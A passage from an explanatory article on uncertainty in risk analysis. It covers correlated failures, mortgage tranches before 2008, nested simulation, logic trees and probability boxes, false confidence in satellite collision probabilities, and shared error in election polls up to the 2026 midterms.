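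Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, argue that the correction overstates the frequency of failures, and that treating the data as uncorrelated gives a more realistic answer, though still too high a one. Whether they are right depends on what the distribution of failure rates describes. If every factory produces a mixture of good and bad valves and an engineer picks two at random, their qualities are independent and 0.0026 is correct. If all valves of one make are alike and the engineer does not know whether this make is good or bad, 0.0050 is correct. A distribution compiled from the records of many plants usually includes both kinds of uncertainty, because plants differ and nobody knows the average exactly. The right answer then lies between the two figures.

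### Common-cause failure

Common-cause failure also makes redundant parts fail together, but through a shared physical cause. A flood can disable both pumps in a room, or a technician can make the same mistake on both. The state-of-knowledge correlation involves no such event. Given the true failure rate, the valves in the example fail independently, and only the engineers' estimates of their failure rates are correlated. Learning the true rate would remove this correlation but not the risk of common-cause failure.

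For reliable parts, common causes usually matter more than the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose each of two valves is known to fail once in 1,000 attempts, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.00005. Separate failures add less than 0.000001, so the total is about 50 times the probability calculated by assuming independence. If the failure rate is uncertain, with an error factor of 3, the correlation raises that total by only about 1 percent. EPRI likewise finds that common causes tend to add more to the average risk than the correlation does.

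The NRC insists that analysts allow for both common causes and the correlation. The two apply to different groups of parts. A common cause might affect the four pumps of a single cooling system, while the correlation links every pump of that type in the plant whose failure rate comes from the same data.

Earthquakes are a common cause of failure. Their timing is aleatory, but each one shakes all the pumps in a building at once. In a report on earthquake risk, the NRC calls the joint probability that two or more parts fail in the shaking "the fundamental question". Identical parts standing next to each other are the obvious candidates for failing together, and for some equipment, how analysts treat this dependence makes an important difference to the plant's estimated risk.

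### Pooled mortgages before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used redundancy to turn risky loans into bonds that investors considered almost riskless. A bank pooled many loans and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, investors in the junior tranche took the first losses, and investors in the senior tranche lost money only after the layers below had nothing left.

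*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with a pool of two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default and otherwise pay a dollar. The pool's senior tranche pays a dollar unless both bonds default, so it works like the pipe with two valves. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1 percent of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time and is no safer than a single bond.

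A larger loan pool protects only against bad luck with individual borrowers. In this invented example, lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, and the senior tranche loses money only if losses exceed 12 percent of the pool, which takes defaults on more than 24 percent of the loans. Analysts estimate a default rate of 5 percent, but there is one chance in twenty that they have misjudged the whole market and the true rate is 30 percent. The average rate is therefore 6.25 percent. The table gives the chance that the senior tranche loses money, first if an analyst treats every loan as an independent 6.25 percent risk, and then if the doubt about the rate applies to all the loans at once.

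| Loans in the pool | Independent risks | Shared doubt about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2 in a billion | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5.0% |

With 10,000 loans, luck averages out almost completely, so whether the senior tranche loses money depends on whether the analysts are right about the market.

The rating agencies' models did include a correlation between defaults, but the correlation and the default rates were estimates too. Coval and colleagues tested how much errors in these estimates matter by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and the default correlation within each pool was 0.2. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche the rest. Then, as many banks did, the researchers pooled the 40 middle tranches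 and divided them into tranches again. The next table gives the ratings, without plus and minus signs, that the securities would deserve at three default rates. AAA is the highest rating, and BBB is the lowest that counts as investment grade.

| Security | 5% default rate | 7.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of a pool | AAA | AAA | A |
| Middle tranche of a pool | BBB | B | CCC |
| Middle tranche of the second round | AAA | BBB | Below the scale |

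Doubling the default rate reduced the first-round senior tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01 percent, although its rating fell. The second-round middle tranche, which began with the same AAA rating, lost half its expected payoff. It was also sensitive to error in the default correlation. When Coval and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6, the tranche's expected payoff fell by a quarter.

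The mortgage market had both kinds of dependence. Falling house prices were a common cause of default, because they left many borrowers owing more than their homes were worth, and the pools often contained loans from the same regions and years. The estimates of default rates also shared an error. Subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history to base the estimates on, and the quality of the loans was falling.

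In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked the rating agency Fitch what its model assumed about house prices. Fitch said the model assumed that prices would keep rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. When First Pacific asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long time, Fitch said the model would break down completely. Fitch's ratings of every mortgage bond it assessed with this model depended on the same assumption.

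In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in pools of mortgages, credit card debt and other consumer loans, including 14 percent of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch created that year, 27 were downgraded to junk. An index of BBB mortgage bonds from early 2007 fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

Shared error was not the only cause of the collapse. Issuers paid the agencies for ratings, and some analysts knew that their models left risks out. One complained in an email that her firm's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Even so, Coval and colleagues think that small errors in the estimates, enlarged by each round of pooling, explain much of the collapse. They recommend that agencies treat default rates and correlations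 as uncertain when they calculate ratings, and accept that far fewer securities would then deserve an AAA rating.

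## Putting lack of knowledge into the calculation

Coval and colleagues want rating agencies to treat default rates as uncertain, and the same advice applies to the numbers and models in any risk estimate.

### Nested simulation

Suppose the engineers of the 4-metre sea wall know that each extra metre of water is rarer, but not by what factor. They consider factors of 5, 10 and 20 equally likely, so the yearly chance of overtopping is 4, 1 or 0.25 percent. To estimate how often the sea will overtop the wall in a century, they can use a nested simulation, which runs one loop inside another.

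1. The outer loop draws what is unknown, here one of the three factors.
2. The inner loop keeps that factor fixed and simulates many centuries of random water levels.
3. The computer records the average number of overtoppings and how much it varied from century to century.
4. The outer loop draws again, and the inner loop starts over.

| Factor | Yearly chance of overtopping | Average overtoppings per century | Variance between centuries |
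|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 4 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The engineers can now split the total variance into a part from chance and a part from ignorance:

total variance = average of the inner variances + variance of the inner averages

The inner variances average 1.69, and the inner averages (4, 1 and 0.25) have a variance of 2.63. Their sum, the total variance, is 4.32, and about 61 percent of it comes from not knowing the factor. The formula holds for the same reason as the earlier split of the mean square error into variance and squared bias.

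Ignorance of the factor accounts for 1.5 percent of the variance over a single year and 94 percent over a thousand years. Luck averages out over the years, but the same unknown factor applies to all of them, like the calibration error in every reading from one thermometer. If the engineers drew a new factor for each simulated year, the variance for a century would be 1.72 instead of 4.32.

The inner loop also needs enough runs. If it simulates only 100 years for each factor, random noise in the estimated yearly chances makes the variance between them 64 percent too large, and an analyst would mistake the excess for lack of knowledge. With 10,000 years per factor the excess is below 1 percent, but a thousand outer draws then require 10 million simulated years.

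Analysts must also decide which inputs belong in the outer loop. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* gives the example of a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall. The starting time and the growth rate both vary at random. Simulations with 100 outer and 100 inner draws gave the same average probability of a leak whichever variable was in the outer loop, but very different upper and lower bounds. Neither variable had an unknown parameter, so the probability of a leak was a fixed number, and the bounds measured only how sensitive the result was to the variable in the outer loop, not any lack of knowledge.

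### Logic trees

Earthquake analysts are often unsure which theory and which numbers to use. Since the 1980s they have handled this with logic trees, which branch wherever scientists disagree. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, describe a simple tree for two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna. It has five models of how often earthquakes happen, each followed by three equations for how hard the ground shakes, making 15 paths. Each branch is weighted by its credibility, and a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. For example, a path through an earthquake model with weight 0.3 and an equation with weight 0.5 has a weight of 0.15.

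Each path through the tree gives an estimate of the hazard, and the mean hazard is the weighted average of these estimates. The invented tree below has three models of how often damaging shaking occurs at a site.

| Model | Weight | Yearly frequency | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 in 10,000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.30 in 10,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 in 10,000 |
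| Mean | | | 1.36 in 10,000 |

The median is 1 in 100,000 because model A alone has more than half the weight. The mean is nearly 14 times the median, and about 74 percent of it comes from model C, the one the analysts believe least. The mean therefore depends heavily on C's weight, which is hard to judge precisely. If the analysts halved that weight to 0.05 and gave the difference to A, the mean would fall by more than a third and the median would stay the same.

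A fourth model has no effect on the mean if the analysts left it out of the tree. Suppose an unmapped fault could shake the site once a century. If the analysts had included it with a weight of 1 percent, the mean would have risen to 2.3 in 10,000. Without it, sampling the tree a billion times would only calculate the 1.36 in 10,000 more precisely. The NRC warns that failing to capture the uncertainty in some inputs can bias the mean.

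The spread of results has the same limitation. In *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues treat the spread as the uncertainty a study captured. A narrow spread can mean that scientists understand a region well, or that analysts considered only a few similar models.

### The mean or the percentiles

Hazard studies commonly publish the mean, the median and several percentiles, and seismologists disagree about which to use. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argue that the mean is always preferable if a decision maker needs a single figure, because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. If damaging shaking would cost a billion dollars, the three models together imply an expected loss of $136,000 a year.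 An owner who used the median would budget for $10,000.

Even a high percentile can be a less cautious estimate than the mean. In the example, the 90th percentile is 1 in 10,000, which is below the mean of 1.36 in 10,000. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used the ratio of mean to median as one of four measures to compare the uncertainty in thirty studies of individual sites.

The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from a review of SSHAC's guidance, describes another problem with percentiles. Unlike the mean, they depend on which uncertainties the analyst labels epistemic. Analysts studying a site in the eastern United States can treat earthquakes as random events scattered over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number and positions are unknown. Both approaches give about the same mean, but the second involves far more epistemic uncertainty and so spreads the percentiles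 much further apart. Likewise, if models A, B and C were instead three kinds of year that occurred at random, in 60, 30 and 10 percent of years, the hazard would be a known 1.36 in 10,000. The median would then be 14 times as large, equal to the mean, although the risk next year would be the same.

Marzocchi and colleagues count Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer, who also wrote in 2005, among those who describe the hazard with percentiles. They defend the practice with an example. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40 and 30 percent of the time, and Tom has three, which land heads 70, 70 and 80 percent of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of that boy's coins, heads will come up 54 percent of the time in the long run. But if one unknown boy tosses one unknown coin forever, the long-run frequency will be 30, 40, 70 or 80 percent, never 54. Marzocchi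 and colleagues think a site is like the single coin, with one true hazard that the mean almost never matches.

This matters when scientists test a hazard study against records. Suppose that 10,000 years of records, pooled from similar sites, contain ten cases of damaging shaking. A tester who treated the mean of 1.36 in 10,000 as the true frequency would calculate the chance of ten or more cases as about two in a million and reject the study. But the study gave a weight of 0.1 to model C, under which ten cases are typical, so the chance of ten or more under the whole tree is about 5 percent.

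Marzocchi and colleagues go further and treat the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of possible expert views. They estimate that distribution and expect the true hazard to lie within it. This method, which they call ensemble modelling, requires the branches to be an unbiased sample of the uncertainty. If every model in the tree leaves out the unmapped fault, the estimated distribution will too.

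For a single choice between known costs, the argument for using the mean is hard to rebut. The expected loss depends only on the mean, and a rational person would make the same bet on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after the coin has landed but is still covered, when it is epistemic. The National Academies panel made this point but noted an exception when the mean may change during a project's lifetime as scientists learn more. If the mean rises above a legal limit, the owner may have to rebuild at great expense, while a fall saves little. In the three-model example, research that proved model C right would multiply the estimate by seven. An owner who expects such research within a few years has a reason to build more strongly now, but the mean alone does not reflect that reason.

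The panel preferred to show how far the estimate might move by listing each expert's own mean rather than a full set of percentiles, because an expert's mean does not depend on which uncertainties are labeled aleatory and which epistemic. It acknowledged that the list is also an imperfect guide, since later evidence may show that every current expert is wrong.

### Intervals and probability boxes

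Logic trees and nested simulations need a weight for every possibility. Ferson objected that analysts often have no basis for such weights, and that assigning weights anyway makes ignorance look like knowledge.

He asked an email list of risk analysts to multiply two numbers, one known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the end points and answered that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probability distribution, and most of them described a simulation that drew each number uniformly from its range. Such a simulation produces central values much more often than extreme ones. It puts the chance of a product above 0.18 at 2.6 percent, although nothing in the question makes high products unlikely.

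The effect grows with the number of unknowns. The sum of ten quantities, each known only to lie between 0 and 1, could be anything from 0 to 10, but a simulation that draws them independently and uniformly will put it between 3.2 and 6.8 about 95 percent of the time. The simulation treats lack of knowledge as random variation, so high values for some quantities tend to offset low values for others. If one mistaken assumption makes all ten quantities high, the errors do not cancel. In *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an email discussion that followed a talk by Joshua Kaizer (2020) of the NRC, Ferson wrote that much epistemic uncertainty takes the form of "bias of imperfectly known size and direction".

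Another of Ferson's examples multiplies a factor known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5 and a typical variation of 20 percent. With a uniform distribution for the factor, his simulation put the product below 1.0 about 15 percent of the time (an exact calculation gives 17.5 percent). If the factor is really 0.2, the product is below 1.0 half the time, whenever the other quantity is below its median, but if the factor is 0.3, this happens only 2 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

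| Limit | Frequency below the limit if the factor is 0.3 | With a uniform factor | If the factor is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 17.5% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 79% | 98% |

The second and last columns are the edges of a probability box, or p-box. A cumulative distribution shows how often a quantity falls below each value, and a p-box is a pair of these distributions that the true one must lie between. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) contrast p-boxes with nested simulation in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. Nested simulation describes uncertainty about a probability with further probabilities, while a p-box gives only the limits and treats no value inside them as more credible than another.

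Bounds also avoid some assumptions about dependence. When the relationship between two inputs is unknown, the result can vary widely, as in Ferson's earlier product of *A* and *B*. But if an analyst knows only a range for one input, the relationship usually no longer matters. The factor is never below 0.2, so the product can fall below 1.0 only when the other quantity is below 5, which happens half the time however the two are related.

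In 1886 Andrey Markov derived a bound of this kind from the average of a positive quantity alone. If the average is 2, at most 20 percent of values can be 10 or more, since a larger share would raise the average above 2. Pafnuty Chebyshev had published bounds in 1874 that also use the standard deviation. If the standard deviation here is 1, at most one value in 64 can be 10 or more. A p-box likewise narrows when more is known about the quantity, and additional runs do not narrow it.

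Ferson accepted that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for expressing belief about a single unknown number. He objected to its use in risk analysis, where readers take 15 percent to mean a frequency. Someone could bet on the product at those odds without believing that it falls below 1.0 in 15 percent of cases.

### False confidence in satellite collisions

Satellite operators face this problem daily. When analysts predict from tracking data that two objects will pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction, the operator must decide whether to move the satellite. Operators usually use the probability of collision as a guide. To calculate it, analysts center a bell curve on the predicted distance between the objects to represent tracking error, then find how much of the curve lies within the objects' combined radius.

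*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a strange property of this probability. Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 50 metres.

| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 1 in 78,000 |
| 35 metres | 1 in 68 |
| 200 metres | 1 in 830 |
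| 1,600 metres | 1 in 51,000 |

In the top row the probability is low because the data are good enough to almost rule out a collision. In the bottom row it is low because the bell curve is spread so widely that hardly any of it lies within 10 metres of the satellite. Specialists call this effect probability dilution. Worse tracking makes the satellite look safer without changing the path of either object.

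Balch and colleagues point out that dilution would make sense if the uncertainty were aleatory. If two satellites are on course to collide and a faulty thruster gives one of them a random push, a stronger push makes a collision less likely, whereas measurement error changes only what the operator knows.

Poor data can even make a warning impossible. The calculated probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit. It is then 1 − exp(−*R*²/2*S*²), where *R* is the combined radius and *S* is the standard deviation of the tracking error. When *S* is ten times *R*, which is common, this maximum is 0.5 percent, so the operator will be at least 99.5 percent confident of safety whatever the estimated miss distance. A NASA group that assesses conjunctions treated a probability above 0.044 percent as high risk. With *S* at ten times *R*, the calculated probability for a head-on collision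 had a 91 percent chance of crossing that threshold. At twenty times, the chance was 65 percent, and above about 34 times, it was zero.

In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 noisy predictions for two objects on course for a direct hit, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres in each direction. In 2 percent of the predictions, the calculated probability fell below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing a conjunction. An operator who expected this threshold to miss at most 1 in 10,000 collisions would be wrong by a factor of 200.

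Balch and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their false confidence theorem covers any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For every such method, there is some false statement to which it will assign at least 99 percent belief in at least 95 percent of repeated data sets. The same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100.

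The proof starts with a small region around the true value. Because the probability density is finite, a small enough region has a probability below 1 percent. Probabilities add up to 1, so the false statement that the value lies outside this region has a probability above 99 percent. In a conjunction that will end in a collision, the 10-metre circle around the satellite is such a region, and the false statement is that the satellites will miss.

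A statistician may find this trivial. If a thermometer is accurate to about 1 degree and the true temperature is 20.3 degrees, anyone should be more than 99.9 percent confident that the temperature is not within 0.001 degrees of 20.3. That statement is false, but believing it would harm nobody. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of such statements is in a sense "obvious", and that this is why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously. He shows that the affected statements are, roughly, those that place a value outside a convex region, such as a circle. "The satellites will miss" has this form, and it matters far more than the statement about the temperature.

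Balch and colleagues recommend drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position in, say, 99.9 percent of cases. The operator moves the satellite whenever the gap between the two ellipsoids is smaller than the objects' combined radius. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this caps the rate of missed collisions at 0.227 percent, even if the errors in the two positions are related in an unknown way. Poor data make the ellipsoids larger and so lead to more caution. Overlap means only that a collision can't be ruled out from the data, not that one is likely.

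Carpenter and colleagues prefer to ask how unlikely the prediction would be if the objects were about to collide. For a direct hit, the chance of a predicted miss of at least *D* is exp(−*D*²/2*S*²). In the four rows of the table, this chance is 1 in 270,000, 36 percent, 97 percent and nearly 100 percent. Only the first prediction is good evidence of safety. They tested a version of the method on 19,317 past encounters, altering each to make one hit and one miss, and it separated hits from misses better than the probability of collision did. They warn operators not to read a value of 10 or 50 percent as the chance of a collision.

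Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, confirmed the problem in a simple case where the satellites barely touch. They proposed distributions whose one-sided statements are true as often as their stated confidence implies. In their example, these distributions gave high confidence in a miss for only 5 percent of data sets. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed that this could work for collisions but showed that the distributions can still give high confidence to other false statements. When the true distance was 2, they tended to give high confidence to the false statement that it was below 1.5 or above 2.5.

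### The Bayesian reply

None of this proves the calculated probability is wrong. Imagine a million conjunctions like the one in the table's bottom row, with a predicted miss of 50 metres and an error of 1,600 metres. If the true positions are scattered around the predictions as the bell curve assumes, about 20 of the million will end in a collision, which matches the calculated rate of 1 in 51,000. An operator who ignores every warning will be right about 999,980 times and wrong about 20 times. Bayesians emphasize that the probability is accurate over the whole million, while Balch and colleagues emphasize the 20 collisions.

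The Bayesian figure assumes that every relative position was equally likely before tracking began. Carpenter and colleagues tried the more realistic assumption that the other object was somewhere in the volume the operators were screening, and concluded that this usually makes little difference. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, are more doubtful and caution that adding up the probabilities of many conjunctions may not give the long-run frequency of collisions.

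Operators also object to the burden of caution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare a diluted probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but better information might easily show that they are. The authors nevertheless advise operators to treat a diluted probability like any other, because moving a satellite uses fuel, interrupts its work and carries risks of its own.

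Hejduk and Snow (2024) add in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that about 92 percent of the objects that could disable a satellite in low orbit are too small to track. Operators accept the risk from these objects because they can do nothing about it, so it would be inconsistent to make large efforts to avoid every poorly tracked object. NASA's group therefore presumes a miss unless the calculated probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000.

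The probability is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to move a satellite on today's data, if the assumptions about positions hold. But it is poor evidence that the satellite is safe, because it does not distinguish the top row of the table from the bottom row. An operator who sees a low probability and a large tracking error has a reason to collect more data while there is still time, as Balch and colleagues recommend when a conjunction is several days away.

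A more general Bayesian objection is that bounds can be too wide to support a decision. The simplified nuclear plant described earlier loses outside power once in ten years. Suppose engineers know only that its generator fails between 0.28 and 2.9 percent of the time, and its crew between 10 and 50 percent. The frequency of core damage then lies between once in 36,000 years and once in 690 years. If core damage would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss is between $28,000 and $1.45 million a year. An improvement that removed the risk for $200,000 a year could cost far more than the expected loss it prevented, or far less.

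The owner still has to decide whether to buy the improvement. Buying it makes sense on average only if the frequency is above once in 5,000 years, so either choice is a bet on whether it is. A Bayesian would rather state that bet as a probability, which others can criticize. The owner could decide by the upper bound instead, but someone who does this for every risk will spend a great deal on dangers that don't exist. Bayesians also doubt that anyone truly knows only a range. Engineers who say that a failure rate lies between 0.28 and 2.9 percent usually find some values in it more believable than others. Ferson complained in the 2020 discussion that O'Hagan sometimes denied that there are cases where only a range is known.

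In the same discussion, Ullrika Sahlin suggested a compromise. She would use frequencies for aleatory uncertainty and subjective probabilities for epistemic uncertainty, and widen a probability into a range when the assessors have reservations about it. As their knowledge improves, the range shrinks toward a single number.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven uses probabilities but thinks they are not enough by themselves. He defines risk as the possible consequences and the uncertainty about them. A probability is one way to express that uncertainty, and it always depends on some background knowledge. He therefore thinks an assessor should report how strong that knowledge is, including which assumptions might fail and what surprises are possible. Of the two low collision probabilities, the assessor would label the knowledge behind 1 in 78,000 strong and the knowledge behind 1 in 51,000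 weak.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does something similar when it attaches both a likelihood and a level of confidence to its findings. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend a proposal to make this practice more systematic, so that decision makers can use the confidence ratings too. An assessor can often choose between a narrow range held with low confidence and a wide range held with high confidence. For the plant, the engineers might have high confidence in the range from once in 36,000 years to once in 690 years, but low confidence in any single figure inside it.

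The owner can use a confidence rating to decide when to look for better evidence or leave a larger margin, but the rating alone does not settle whether to spend the $200,000. The rating is also the judgement of the people who made the estimate, so analysts who have never thought of the unmapped fault may rate their knowledge of the site as strong.

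## Election polls: a shared error that can be measured

Election polls are easier to check than estimates of satellite collisions or nuclear accidents, because officials eventually count the votes. An operator who moves a satellite never learns whether it would have collided, and the owner of a nuclear plant cannot look up its true accident rate. In the last weeks of a campaign, many organizations estimate the vote in the same race. The scatter of the polls around their average shows their random error, and the gap between that average and the result is mostly shared error.

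In 1948 the major American polls that interviewed set quotas of different kinds of people all predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. After that failure, pollsters moved to random sampling, which gave them a formula for their error. If a race is close, a random sample of 800 voters has a standard error of √(0.25/800), or 1.8 percentage points, and the pollster reports a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The formula covers only the chance involved in picking the sample. It doesn't account for the people who refuse to answer, often more than nine in ten of those a pollster tries to reach, and it assumes the pollster knows who will vote.

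### The error in 4,221 polls

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state races between 1998 and 2014. It used polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, so that few voters would have changed their minds after the interviews. It measured error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, which leaves out undecided voters and minor candidates. The root mean square error was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins of error implied.

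| Office | Polls | Races | Root mean square error (points) | Error expected from random sampling | Results inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 241 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 188 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% |
| President | 1,496 | 179 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

Over all the races, the errors were centered near zero, so the polls had no lasting lean toward either party. Each poll might be unbiased but noisier than the formula allows, or the polls of any one race might lean the same way, with the leans canceling across hundreds of races. To choose between these explanations, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls within each race, then did the same with simulated polls that used perfect random samples, first at full size and then with half as many respondents, which doubles the variance. The real averages lay further from the election results than either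 set of simulated averages, especially in races for senator and governor, so extra noise could not explain the gap.

Their model gives each race its own shared error. For a poll with *n* respondents taken *t* days before the election, the Republican's share *y* is a draw from a normal distribution with mean *p* and variance σ², where

logit(*p*) = logit(*v*) + α + β*t*

σ² = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + κ²

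Here *v* is the Republican's share in the election, and logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), which keeps every predicted share between 0 and 100 percent. The shared error is α + β*t*, with one α and one β for all the polls of a race, so the error can drift as the election approaches. The term κ² is scatter beyond random sampling, including the habits of particular polling firms. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues first ran the model on simulated random samples, which had no shared error, and it estimated 0.2 points. On the real polls, the average estimated shared error, ignoring direction, was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races.

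These figures show how little averaging polls can reduce the error. If shared errors in Senate races follow a bell curve, an average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The shared error then accounts for half of the total variance of a Senate poll. The values in the table come from the formula for samples that share an error.

| Senate polls in the average | Typical error of the average (points) | Typical error if the polls were random samples |
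|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

By this calculation, any number of polls of one Senate race is worth at most about two polls with independent errors.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggested three sources for the shared error. Pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar guesses about who will vote, so an unexpected turnout throws off all their polls. They also correct for refusals in similar ways, which fail in similar ways. Finally, some respondents may misreport their intentions to every pollster who calls. The shared errors were also correlated between races in the same state, with correlations between two offices ranging from 0.39 to 0.50.

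Some apparent polling error may come from voters changing their minds. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) modeled voters' preferences as changing at random from day to day, polls as noisy measurements of those preferences, and the election as one exact measurement. They concluded that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by 10 percent for presidential races and 25 percent for Senate races. A 25 percent reduction would lower the Senate figure from 2.1 points to about 1.6. They also showed that under the 2018 model, the direction of a state's error could change depending on how many days of polling an analyst included.

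The finding that real error is twice the reported margin also became a popular rule of thumb. A reader of *Survey Statistics*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, objected in the comments that bias does not scale with sample size. Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, agreed that the factor of 2 had been a convenient summary and that treating it as a general rule was "problematic". With a shared error of 2.6 points, a poll of 800 people needs an interval of about ±6 points, close to the ±7 that comes from doubling its reported ±3.5. A poll of 80,000 people would still need about ±5, but doubling its reported ±0.35 gives only ±0.7.

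### Which way the polls miss

Most assessments of American polls use the margin between the candidates instead of one candidate's share. If a poll shows a race at 52 to 48 and the result is 50 to 50, the share is off by 2 points and the margin by 4, so errors in margins look about twice as large as errors in shares.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviews the accuracy of polls after presidential elections. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* covers polls for all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign. The 2026 figure comes from G. Elliott Morris, who runs a polling newsletter and served on AAPOR's task force. It is not strictly comparable with AAPOR's figures because it uses averages of polls from the last three weeks.

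| Election | Average error in the Democratic margin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points too high | AAPOR |
| 2018 | 0.1 too high | AAPOR |
| 2020 | 4.6 too high | AAPOR |
| 2022 | 0.6 too low | AAPOR |
| 2024 | 2.7 too high | AAPOR |
| 2026 | 3.5 too low | Morris |

Since the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often. They overestimated Democrats in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, a run that AAPOR called historically rare, and many people expected this to continue. But if errors in either direction were equally likely and independent between elections, three in a row would favor the same party a quarter of the time. As recently as 2012, national presidential polls had put the Democratic margin 3 points too low. Donald Trump was also on the ballot in all three of the later elections, and AAPOR said it was unclear whether the problem would continue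 without him.

The error reversed in November 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, against a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. They beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by about 9 points in Texas and North Carolina and almost 10 in Georgia. Three days after the vote, *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) reported a Pew Research Center count in which Democratic candidates beat their averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor.

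If the errors in the 22 Senate races had been independent, with each equally likely to favor either party, a split of 18 to 4 or more lopsided would have had about one chance in 230. The national vote for the House of Representatives is even stronger evidence of a shared error. The pollster Peter Kellner (2026) noted in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* that the polls showed Democrats ahead by 8.8 points when they were heading for a lead of almost 14. Chance could explain a miss that large in one poll but not in an average of more than 20, which would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if each poll had 1,000 respondents.

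Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five polling organizations on the six Senate races that forecasters had rated toss-ups. Average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, but every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat.

Morris calls 2026 the first time since 2012 that the polls underestimated Democrats overall. AAPOR's figures show that they also did so in 2022, though by only 0.6 points, and *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) reported that Senate polls had leaned Republican in both 2018 and 2022. Whether the polls underestimated Democrats in a given year depends on which races and polls an analyst averages, but 2026 was the first large miss in that direction for more than a decade.

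### Suspected causes of the 2026 miss

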